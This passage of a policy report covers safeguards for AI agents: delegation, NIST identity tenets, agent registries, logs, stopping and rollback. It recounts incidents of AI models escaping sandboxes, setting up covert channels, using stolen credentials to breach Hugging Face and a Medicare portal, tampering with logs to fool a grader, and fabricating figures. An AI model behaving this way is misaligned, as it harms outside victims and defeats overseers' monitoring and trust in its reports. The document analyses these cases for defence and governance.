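Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. It requires that *P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁, where *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the sets of actions that the three may take, so nobody can pass on a power they don't have. If the currency service is compromised, an attacker can at worst send $1,000 to a genuine supplier.

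For money, it isn't enough to require that an agent pass on no more authority than it has. An agent with permission to spend $1,000 could give three other agents permission to spend $1,000 each. Each permission is within the limit, but together they allow $3,000. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total of spending under the original permission, and the payment service is well placed to do this because every payment goes through it.

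Cancelling permission is also harder in a chain of agents. If the owner withdraws her agent's permission at noon, the hired agent may still have a token that works until that night. The payment service could check the original permission each time a token is used, or every token could expire soon after it is issued.

Current standards can record a chain like this but do little to enforce it. OAuth Token Exchange, the standard for putting a user and an agent in the same token, can also list earlier agents. But under the standard, services base their decisions on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. The issuing server also decides whether a new token grants less access than the old one. According to Darinor, as of September nobody was enforcing the delegation chain, and most agent software didn't use even the basic token that names a user and an agent.

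Limiting an agent's authority is also harder when the agents belong to different companies. Two established protocols let one company accept people's logins from another without handling their passwords, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that no such protocol has been adopted for agents. Without one, the payment service may have no reason to trust a token from an unfamiliar company, and the hired agent may end up using the shop's own key.

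### NIST's ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published on 27 October 2026, lists principles for agent identity that apply to consumers as well as companies. The principles came from a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which had asked for comments in February. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) included questions as basic as how AI agents differ from other software agents, and received more than 600 responses.

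Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles together require every agent to have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. What the agent is permitted to do should be separate from what it decides to try. A record that the agent can't alter should show what it did.

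Organisations are meant to apply the tenets according to the risk of each transaction and to use them in combination. Stopping a confused deputy, for instance, takes four things, which are easy to see in the Hartley payment:

- Delegation: the token names both the owner and the agent.
- Least privilege: it permits one payment to one supplier.
- Separation of policy: the payment limits are stored where the model can't rewrite them.
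- Deterministic decisions: ordinary code compares the request with the token, and the same request always gets the same answer.

The last two matter most for agents because they still hold when planted text has completely fooled the model. According to NIST, "guardrails alone are insufficient".

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Its project is meant to close the gap through demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The guide does not exist yet, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", US federal agencies' term for AI since an executive order in September.) Ryan Galluzzo, one of Booth's co-authors, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when the centre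 starts this kind of work.

### What each specification supplies

The parts for the Hartley payment come from several bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. The OpenID Foundation works on logins that carry over from one organisation to another, and the FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys.

| Specification | What it would do for the shop | Status |
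|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Let the owner grant access without sharing a password | Established standard |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Put the owner and the agent in one token | Standard since January 2020, but little used for agents |
| Rich Authorization Requests | State the payee and the amount | Existing standard, which each service has to adopt |
| DPoP | Make a stolen token useless without the agent's key | Available now |
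| SPIFFE | Give each running program a name and short-lived proof of it | Available now, mainly for companies |
| WIMSE | Carry that kind of identity across different systems | In development at the IETF |
| Transaction Tokens | Pass authority along a chain and narrow it | In development |
| AuthZEN | Let a service ask a separate policy program for a decision | Published by the OpenID Foundation |
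| OIDC-A | Add agents and delegation chains to OpenID logins | Draft proposal |
| FIDO's work on agents | Tie an agent's login credential to its user | In early phases in August |

SPIFFE would establish that the program making the request is the shop's invoice agent, and OAuth would establish what the owner has allowed that agent to do. A company that adopts only SPIFFE will be able to identify an agent that empties its account, but will still need a way to limit what the agent can do.

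The unfinished parts mostly concern chains of agents and dealings between organisations. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. Besides the groups working on OAuth and WIMSE, the meeting included AUDIT, a "birds of a feather" session on delegation and traceability for agents. The IETF holds such sessions before deciding whether to set up a working group, so a standard for tracing delegation will probably not be ready soon. The OpenID Foundation (2026) likewise told NIST in March that the identity systems agents depend on were still maturing.

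Payment protocols add evidence of what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" that record what the user has authorised the agent to buy. According to Hadfield and colleagues, existing and proposed standards already support payments backed by proof of user intent. Such proof would help a user dispute a payment she never approved, and would help a merchant show that a user had approved a payment before changing her mind.

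Inside a company, one department can choose the specifications and require every internal system to follow them. NIST considers consumers the harder case, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. It warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### A registry for strangers' agents

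Hartley Dairy can't use any of these specifications to find out whom to contact if an unfamiliar agent orders 400 litres of milk and never pays. Chan and colleagues proposed agent IDs for this purpose in 2025, and Hadfield and colleagues have since reported a more concrete design from their workshop.

An agent would first register with an independent registry, which would link it to a legally responsible person or company and issue it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that a user has a different identifier at each service, so services can't match their records. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the driver. Unlike a pairwise identifier, however, a licence plate is the same for everyone who sees it.

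The registry would also keep an agent profile with four kinds of information:

- the models the agent uses, the company that provides it, and any evaluations of either
- the principal's identity
- what the agent may do, and who authorised it
- anything else the setting requires, such as a general statement of the agent's purpose

Other parties would choose how much to check. A website selling a $3 newspaper might ignore identity. Hartley Dairy might confirm that the customer's agent has a valid identifier, and a bank might ask to see the principal's name and the agent's authority before moving a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive information and release it only through due process after an agent had caused harm.

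They think the system could start without new legislation or a new government body. The technology could plausibly be built that way, but it is much less certain that participation would follow.

### Copies, thefts and agents that never register

Agents are easy to copy. Hadfield and colleagues note that they can fork into separate versions, exist as identical clones or merge, and that an ID system should cope with agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Registering every 20-millisecond agent seems impractical. It would be simpler to register the shop's main agent and have it issue short-lived credentials to its copies, each with its own number.

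The registry could then still identify the owner, whichever copy caused the trouble. Limits would have to cover all the copies together. If the shop's agent may spend $6,000 a week and makes nine copies of itself, all ten must share the $6,000 rather than spend $60,000. If a copy includes the private key, no service can tell it from the original, so the key should be stored where it can't be copied along with the agent, such as in a security chip.

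Registration can also become outdated. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, calls one form of this "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while the trust placed in it stays the same (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). The shop's agent might register in May and then get a new model, six new skills and a poisoned memory. Kantara also warns about identities that remain valid after their agents are gone, and unused credentials that an attacker could revive. Registrations should therefore expire, and a major change to the agent should require a new one.

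Anyone who has seen an agent's identifier can copy it, so a service has to require proof that the agent holds the matching private key. Anyone can also copy the text that Amazon now requires agents to send with their requests, which Infosecurity Magazine compares to stating one's name at an unmonitored door.

Agents can also steal credentials. During a security evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update's article on Kantara, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up an unauthorised way to communicate, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared what they learned about getting in. Credentials tied to a key or set to expire within minutes would have been much less useful to them, though they also exploited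 software flaws.

An agent with a genuine identifier can still be hijacked. If a hidden instruction makes the shop's agent send fraudulent orders, the registry will lead investigators to the shop owner, who is herself a victim. They may be able to trace the instruction through her records, but it would be unfair to treat registration as proof of guilt. A criminal could also pay somebody with a clean record to register an agent for him, as money launderers already do with bank accounts.

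Agents that never register are the scheme's greatest weakness. A thief has no reason to register his agent, which can pose as a person. John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's group on digital identity risk, considers this one of the biggest risks. Checking is optional, so an unregistered agent can deal with anyone who doesn't check. If more businesses do check, human customers may have to prove that they aren't agents, a drawback that Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge. Even if governments made registration compulsory, it would only work where somebody checked.

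A registered agent isn't necessarily safe. Amarinder Jassal of Saviynt, another seller of identity software, told Computer Weekly that no authority can certify that an agent isn't malicious or working for someone who is. The profile can show which evaluations an agent has had, but the other party must decide how much to trust them.

### Who could watch the owner

Flanagan asks how identifying agents will affect the people they act for. An agent may deal with a hundred businesses in a week on matters its owner would rather keep private, including her health, debts and politics. If the agent used the same identifier each time, anyone who collected the records could reconstruct much of her life.

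Pairwise identifiers, which give an agent a different ID for each organization it deals with, would stop a pharmacy and a lender from matching their records by ID. They are less effective if both can read the agent's profile, since an unusual combination of model, purpose and spending limit might identify the agent's user. They also hinder reputation systems, because one supplier can't warn the others about an agent except through the registry.

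The registry is the larger privacy problem because it can connect every identifier to a person. If businesses contact it each time they deal with an agent, it can also record which businesses the agent uses. The agent could instead carry a statement signed by the registry, which a business could check without contacting anyone. However, a cancelled identifier would keep working until the statement expired. If statements lasted a day, the registry would have a record of which days an agent was active but not which businesses it used. That seems a good compromise for ordinary purchases.

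A due-process requirement for releasing names protects people only as well as their country's courts do. A government could order the registry to name the person whose agent had been reading about a protest. Splitting the records between two organisations would make misuse harder, and not collecting them would be safer still. The case for a registry is therefore strong for opening a bank account or ordering genetic material, but weak for reading a web page.

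### Limits on agents' access to money

A token that authorises a single payment doesn't stop an agent from accumulating wealth, because the agent could make thousands of small, authorised deals and keep the proceeds. Hadfield and colleagues point out that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents carry out transactions and don't address this problem.

Besides transaction limits and account freezes, they suggest thorough compliance checks before an agent may transact. For agents that use cryptocurrency instead, they considered extending to the whole economy the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. They judged that this would be onerous and hard to apply uniformly, so they would start with the models' own behaviour.

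Training models to avoid cryptocurrency unless a human asks for it takes little effort and is worth doing. It won't restrain a criminal, who will explicitly ask the model to use cryptocurrency, or someone who retrains a freely available model to drop the rule. It is more useful against a mainstream model that starts collecting money without being asked.

A simpler restriction that would cover most ordinary uses is to let an agent spend from its principal's account within set limits, but not open or own an account itself. The shop's agent could still do its job, since it only pays the shop's bills. The bank would always have a human or a company to call, and any money the agent earned would go into an account that somebody else could freeze. Agents that run whole businesses would need different rules.

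### Grades for identity and authority

The grades are for December 2026. "Inside a company" means one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. "On the open web" means the agent deals with people and businesses its owner doesn't control.

| Part | Inside a company | On the open web | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Available but optional | Specified or prototyped | Companies can buy this now; drafts such as OIDC-A exist, but businesses share no adopted protocol |
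| Tokens in place of passwords | Available but optional | Available but optional | OAuth is established, but a service has to offer it |
| Tokens limited to one payee and amount | Available but optional | Specified or prototyped | The standards exist; few outside services can be expected to check such limits yet |
| Credential injection | Available but optional | Available but optional | It needs only a proxy on the owner's side |
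| Proof that a person approved | Available but optional | Specified or prototyped | A company can require a passkey tap; iProov has only just released HAPS |
| Authority that narrows along a chain | Specified or prototyped | Specified or prototyped | Transaction Tokens are in development; Darinor found no enforcement in September |
| Registry of agents | Available but optional | Missing | Vendors sell internal registries; the public one is an outline without technical specifications |
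| Limits on how much money agents can accumulate | Not applicable | Missing | Hadfield and colleagues found in August that payment protocols leave this unaddressed |

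## How are an agent's actions recorded, stopped and repaired?

Narrow permissions make a bad payment less likely, but one will eventually get through. The shop's owner then has to find out what her agent did, stop it from doing more, and recover what she can. These tasks are much easier if she has prepared for them.

### What a log has to contain

OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session, but a conversation alone may not explain why money left an account. A useful log has at least five pieces of information about every action. For the Hartley Dairy payment, they might be:

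| What the log records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner's message on Friday: "Pay the invoices that came in this week" |
| Source | An invoice attached to an email from Hartley Dairy |
| Tool call | Pay $2,400 to the account ending 0926 |
| Authority used | A single-payment token that the owner approved on her phone |
| Result | The payment service accepted the request and returned a reference number |

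An investigator needs a record of the instruction's source to tell whether a payment resulted from a hidden line in an invoice or a mistake by the model. She also needs a record of the authority the agent acted under, to tell whether the owner approved the payment or the agent found an old key. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* adds a snapshot of the agent's configuration and a list of its tools, since both may have changed before anyone investigates.

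The log should include refused requests too. Four refusals followed by a success suggest that the agent was looking for a way around its limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends that the program that grants or refuses permission record each decision and the policy version it applied, so that nobody has to rely on the model's reasoning.

A log this detailed also contains private information about customers and staff. The owner can restrict who reads it and delete old entries. But a planted instruction may sit unused in the agent's memory for weeks, so deleting entries after a few days would destroy the evidence she needs.

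### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

If the owner asks her agent what happened, it will write a plausible answer that may be wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that could not find some earnings figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. During training, another OpenAI model altered summaries of its work to hide mistakes from users.

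The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from an automated grader. OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. The episode is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't write to them.

The receiving system's record is stronger evidence than the agent's own record because it doesn't depend on what the agent reports. A payment service, for example, records the payments it made. But its record can't show why the agent requested a payment, and if the agent used its owner's password, the record will show only the owner's name. An investigator therefore needs both records, and can start by checking any action that appears in only one of them.

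### How to detect changes to a log

An owner or a software vendor might also want to alter a log. One defence is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone changes record 5, its fingerprint and every later one no longer match. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a free program by Brian Kuan that keeps such a chain for an agent's tool calls, data access and approvals.

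Anyone who holds the whole file can still delete a record and recompute every fingerprint after it. To detect this, an outside witness has to store the number of records and the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. If the witness noted 412 records on Tuesday and the file has 409 on Wednesday, at least three records are missing. Kuan plans to sell a witness service, but a witness is needed whoever provides it. Even a witness can't reveal an action that the agent's software never recorded.

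An agent's log can also be too long for people to review unaided. The Hugging Face attack involved about 17,600 actions, and Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one a minute would need twelve days without a break. Software has to review most of the log and alert someone to the few events that matter.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to have no direct internet access, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's August technical report, and agents looked elsewhere for the answers.

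In May, agents began leaving each other notes on an internal server that their sandboxes shared for software packages. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents' activity knocked the server out on 4 July. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

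Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure using exposed login credentials they had found, which belonged to the site's users, and flaws in its systems. Among other things, they downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their attempts failed, as Hugging Face's reconstruction shows, but that the actions together gradually opened a way in.

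Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the package server. The following day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

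OpenAI's alarms had worked several times before the breach, but the company had no clear rule for when an alarm should stop a test. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't realise how significant the agents' notes were. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, though that is its own estimate, made with hindsight. The 30-minute rule is still a clear improvement because staff are now expected to pause the work when they are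 unsure.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on an outside examination of part of the incident, which took a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices for the evaluator METR. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' wider effort to cheat on the test. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on any task, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

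### The Medicare portal

The breach in Australia was smaller but took far longer to come to light. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes health statistics. It read some internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

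The government's systems didn't detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". It sent the message to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

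| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI told those affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay from the start of the breach | 9 days | 83 days |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the last 29 days of the Medicare delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent the agency a provisional notice in August, before it finished. The agency could then have searched its own records and fixed the flaw a month earlier.

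The official account also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy prime minister in September as saying that the agent's dealings with three other government sites appeared entirely normal. The later timeline shows that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

### What other developers have disclosed

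OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September. In two of them, agents put files on the public internet without being told to. A month later it disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

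OpenAI has acknowledged some cases only after outsiders made them public. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

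During a security test at Google, a configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access, and the agent entered three real systems before it identified the mistake and stopped. Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix builds controls for agents, describes the incident in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute responded faster. In July its agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In one run, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

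The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. This count can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows the total number of comparable runs and a company that searches harder will find more incidents.

The shop owner's case also differs from the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute disclosed in July and August. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that those incidents came from security tests with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions. In OpenAI's later experiments, using the company's production harness and instructions could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if companies with full-time security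 teams took weeks to notice a breach, a shop with none could easily miss one.

### The American practices for control incidents

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for control incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines these as incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The actions needn't harm an outsider or involve hacking, and unauthorised payments are one example. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

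The Hugging Face breach was both a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, and a control incident, in which an AI system is the source.

The practices cover five stages. The table compares some of them with that case. The agencies wrote the practices afterwards, so OpenAI was not breaking them at the time.

| Stage | What the practices recommend | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
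|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Minimal access, a short list of permitted addresses, a fast way to stop agents, drills | Many sandboxes shared one credential for the package server |
| Detect | Monitoring of the model, harness, computer and network, by monitors the agent can't reach | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July did not lead to a lasting halt |
| Respond | Automatic shutdown, preserved evidence, revoked credentials, checks on similar agents | OpenAI stopped the tests after the alert on 19 July |
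| Recover | No restart until the containment works | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
| Report | Notices to affected parties and government, and information for the public | Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it |

To detect an agent that has left its permitted area, the agencies suggest "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate job would use. Any attempt to use the password is a strong sign that an agent has strayed. According to the summary in National Law Review, the agencies also want people to verify the key facts of an investigation, and models from a different family than the agent's to cross-check them.

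After an incident, operators can replay it to confirm that the new controls would catch it. This is worth doing, but it might not have helped in July, because the agents escaped through a flaw that was still unknown when OpenAI rebuilt the server. Operators also need people and other models to look for new escape routes before a restart.

### Two limits of the practices

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. CISA describes a narrower target, particularly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that aren't public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The shop owner could limit her agent's network access and keep a log, but she can't preserve the weights of a model that belongs to OpenAI or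 Anthropic.

NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to cover AI and may update its guide to managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The practices also exclude prompt injection from control incidents. If a hidden line in an invoice directs the shop's agent to pay a thief, the agencies treat the payment as an instructed action, because an adversary directed it. If, without instruction, the agent splits a large invoice to get around a payment limit, that could be a control incident, though the shop may lose the same amount in both cases.

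An agent that departs from its task without an attacker's involvement may need retraining, whereas one that followed instructions planted by an attacker needs better protection from such text. Ordinary cybersecurity rules may already cover the second case. Responders usually don't know the cause when they have to act, so they should stop the agent and preserve the evidence first, and classify the incident later.

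The definition is also hard to apply when agents influence each other. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the Hugging Face attack, and it isn't obvious whether an agent that followed such a message was "instructed" by an adversary.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed (Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). Mitiga has a commercial interest in organisations worrying about this, but the Medicare case supports his argument. Under the practices, developers should notify affected parties, but compliance is voluntary, and a victim that can't detect a breach itself has to wait for the developer to find it.

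### How to stop an agent

As Summer Yue found, a reliable stop can't depend on the agent reading a message and obeying it. If the shop owner saw a payment she didn't recognise, she should do the following, in roughly this order:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials at the payment service and the mail provider, from a different device. This works even if the agent is still running.
2. End the harness's process and every program it started. Closing the chat window isn't enough, and a skill's script may keep running after the harness has stopped.
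3. Cancel scheduled jobs, including any that restart the agent when the computer starts.
4. Halt the agent's sub-agents, and tell any outside company whose agent it hired.
5. Look for actions that are still waiting on other services, such as a payment set for Monday.

Revoking the agent's credentials first gives the operator time to copy the logs before shutting anything down. It may also leave a job half done, for example with three of six invoices paid, so the operator needs the payment service's records to see where the agent stopped.

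Key material left behind by earlier agents survived OpenAI's first clean-up attempt. On 19 July, agents from another model found it and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the old credentials would not have prevented this, so OpenAI also had to replace the key that produced them.

On 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 23 July, staff reported shutting down everything running the family of models most responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

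They could have found it sooner with a complete list of what was running. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud service, advises companies to list each AI system's accounts, keys and delegated permissions in advance, and to decide which parts they can cut off without halting the business. For the shop, this could be a single printed page listing the accounts the agent uses and how to suspend each one.

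### What rollback can and can't repair

After stopping the agent, the owner has to deal with what it did. An action is reversible if she can restore things to how they were. It is compensable if she can make up for it with another action, which usually takes some money or effort. If neither is possible, it is irreversible.

| Kind of action | In the shop | In the two breaches | What rollback can do |
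|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent renames a folder of invoices | A test file on the Medicare server | Delete the addition or restore the earlier version |
| Compensable | The agent orders too much milk | Stolen login credentials | Return the goods or replace the credentials |
| Irreversible | The agent emails the customer list to a stranger | Copies of private code | Nothing; the owner can only warn people and limit further harm |

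An action can move down this table as time passes and it becomes harder to reverse. The owner can cancel a payment while it is on hold. After it goes through, she can ask a genuine supplier for a refund, but a thief will withdraw the money and disappear. Holding unusual payments for a day therefore gives her time to cancel them, with little inconvenience. Similarly, an agent should move deleted files to a recoverable folder instead of erasing them.

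Repairs to a chain of actions usually have to run backwards. If the agent ordered milk, paid for it and booked a delivery, the owner should cancel the delivery, ask for the refund and then cancel the order. Engineers have long handled failed transactions across several databases this way, with a compensating action for each completed step. Each compensating action should also be safe to repeat, so that a lost connection doesn't produce two refunds.

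Restoring an old copy of everything is simpler but can erase good work, such as orders that staff entered after the agent's mistake. It can also erase evidence, so the owner should save the logs first. She shouldn't let the agent that caused the problem do the repair, at least until she knows why it happened. The agent's memory may need restoring too.

### Where incidents get reported

The shop owner could report the incident to her bank, the harness's maintainers and the public AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. The database lists the Medicare breach under *Services Australia*. It relies heavily on press coverage and volunteers, so it is much less likely to include a false payment of $2,400 than a break-in at a government website.

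AI developers can report details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, in addition to any reporting the law requires. OpenAI also has its own scheme, in which any employee can flag a case and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. A published report describes what happened, any harm and how the company found out. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no common standard for such reports.

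The company therefore still decides which of its own failures to publish. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The six days at OpenAI were a useful start, but OpenAI could have kept the investigators out.

Near-misses matter because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The forbidden internet access in May was a warning that other developers could have learned from before July. The *Eurasia Review* article proposes a standard record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what effects it had. If everyone recorded the same five items, investigators could compare cases across companies and countries.

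Incident reports describe single events. To show wider patterns, Hadfield and colleagues propose model deployment cards, which AI companies would publish regularly, perhaps every quarter. A card would report how released models behave in use, including how often they cheat and any successful attempts to bypass their safeguards. It would also cover models used inside the company, with figures on escape attempts and collusion between agents. Companies could share some of the information only with auditors or regulators. The scheme could start as voluntary, in the hope that one company's card would put pressure on the others.

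Most of the data already exists, so the cards would be fairly easy to produce, but comparing them would be difficult. If one company reports 40 escape attempts and another reports 4, the first may have worse models, more agents or better monitoring. The cards would need common definitions, the number of runs examined and a description of how the company searched them. They would also need corrections after publication. A card for April to June, published in July, would have left out the Medicare breach because OpenAI hadn't found it yet.

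### Grades for records, stopping and repair

These grades are for December 2026. "Deployers" are people and companies that use agents built on someone else's model. Grades marked provisional are based on the sources described here, not on a survey of products.

| Part | AI developers | Deployers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic record of an agent's actions | In general use (provisional) | In general use | OpenAI could search billions of past runs; OpenClaw saves transcripts by default |
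| Log that reveals tampering | Available but optional | Available but optional | Halo-record is free, but needs an outside witness |
| Monitoring with a duty to pause | Available but optional | Specified or prototyped | OpenAI has a 30-minute rule; SC Media outlines a programme for deployers |
| One control that stops every part of an agent | Specified or prototyped | Missing (provisional) | OpenAI was building one for its tests in August; the shop owner has to take each step by hand |
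| Rollback of files and settings | Available but optional | Available but optional | Backups and clean rebuilds do this |
| Rollback across outside services | Missing (provisional) | Missing (provisional) | Refunds and cancellations depend on each service |
| Official guidance on control incidents | Available but optional | Missing | The October practices are mainly for developers; NIST has only planned wider guidance |
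| Incident reporting | Available but optional | Available but optional | Developers can report to NIST and the NSA, and anyone can use the AI Incident Database |
| Model deployment cards | Missing | Not applicable | The August proposal lists possible contents but doesn't define the measures |

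## Who can require this infrastructure, and who will build it?

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. OpenAI decides which of its own incidents to publish, and the shop's owner decides whether to turn on a sandbox. How widely these safeguards are adopted will depend on who gains from building them and who has the power to require them.

### Why useful safeguards go unbuilt

A new user can tell within an hour whether an agent can pay invoices, but not whether its sandbox would withstand an attack. Harness makers therefore compete mainly on convenience. If one product starts work immediately and another first requires the user to list suppliers and permitted addresses, most people will probably choose the first.

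The people an agent harms often aren't the harness maker's customers. If the shop's agent leaks customers' addresses, or orders milk from Hartley Dairy and never pays, the loss falls on people who had no say in how the owner set up the agent. The owner has some reason to protect them, but the harness maker has less because it has never heard of them.

Shared protocols are delayed for a different reason: the companies that would have to adopt them can each sensibly wait for the other. A payment service gains nothing by accepting single-payment tokens until agents can request them, and a harness maker has no reason to add those requests until payment services accept the tokens.

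Projects can also lack money and staff. OpenClaw began as one man's weekend project, and by summer 2026 it was reporting 4.5 million new agents a week. A US non-profit foundation now runs it with six paid engineers and many volunteers, and its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers who work on security and ClawHub. Most of the thirty comparable projects that Li and colleagues listed are unlikely to attract that much help.

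### What the market may supply

Alan Chan, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, is more optimistic. His *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* argues that private companies have good reasons to build most of this infrastructure. People prefer agents they can control, so developers will offer spending limits, previews and undo functions. Agents are also more useful if they can interact with websites and each other, and websites want to admit paying customers' agents while keeping out spam. He therefore expects companies to build identification and communication protocols too.

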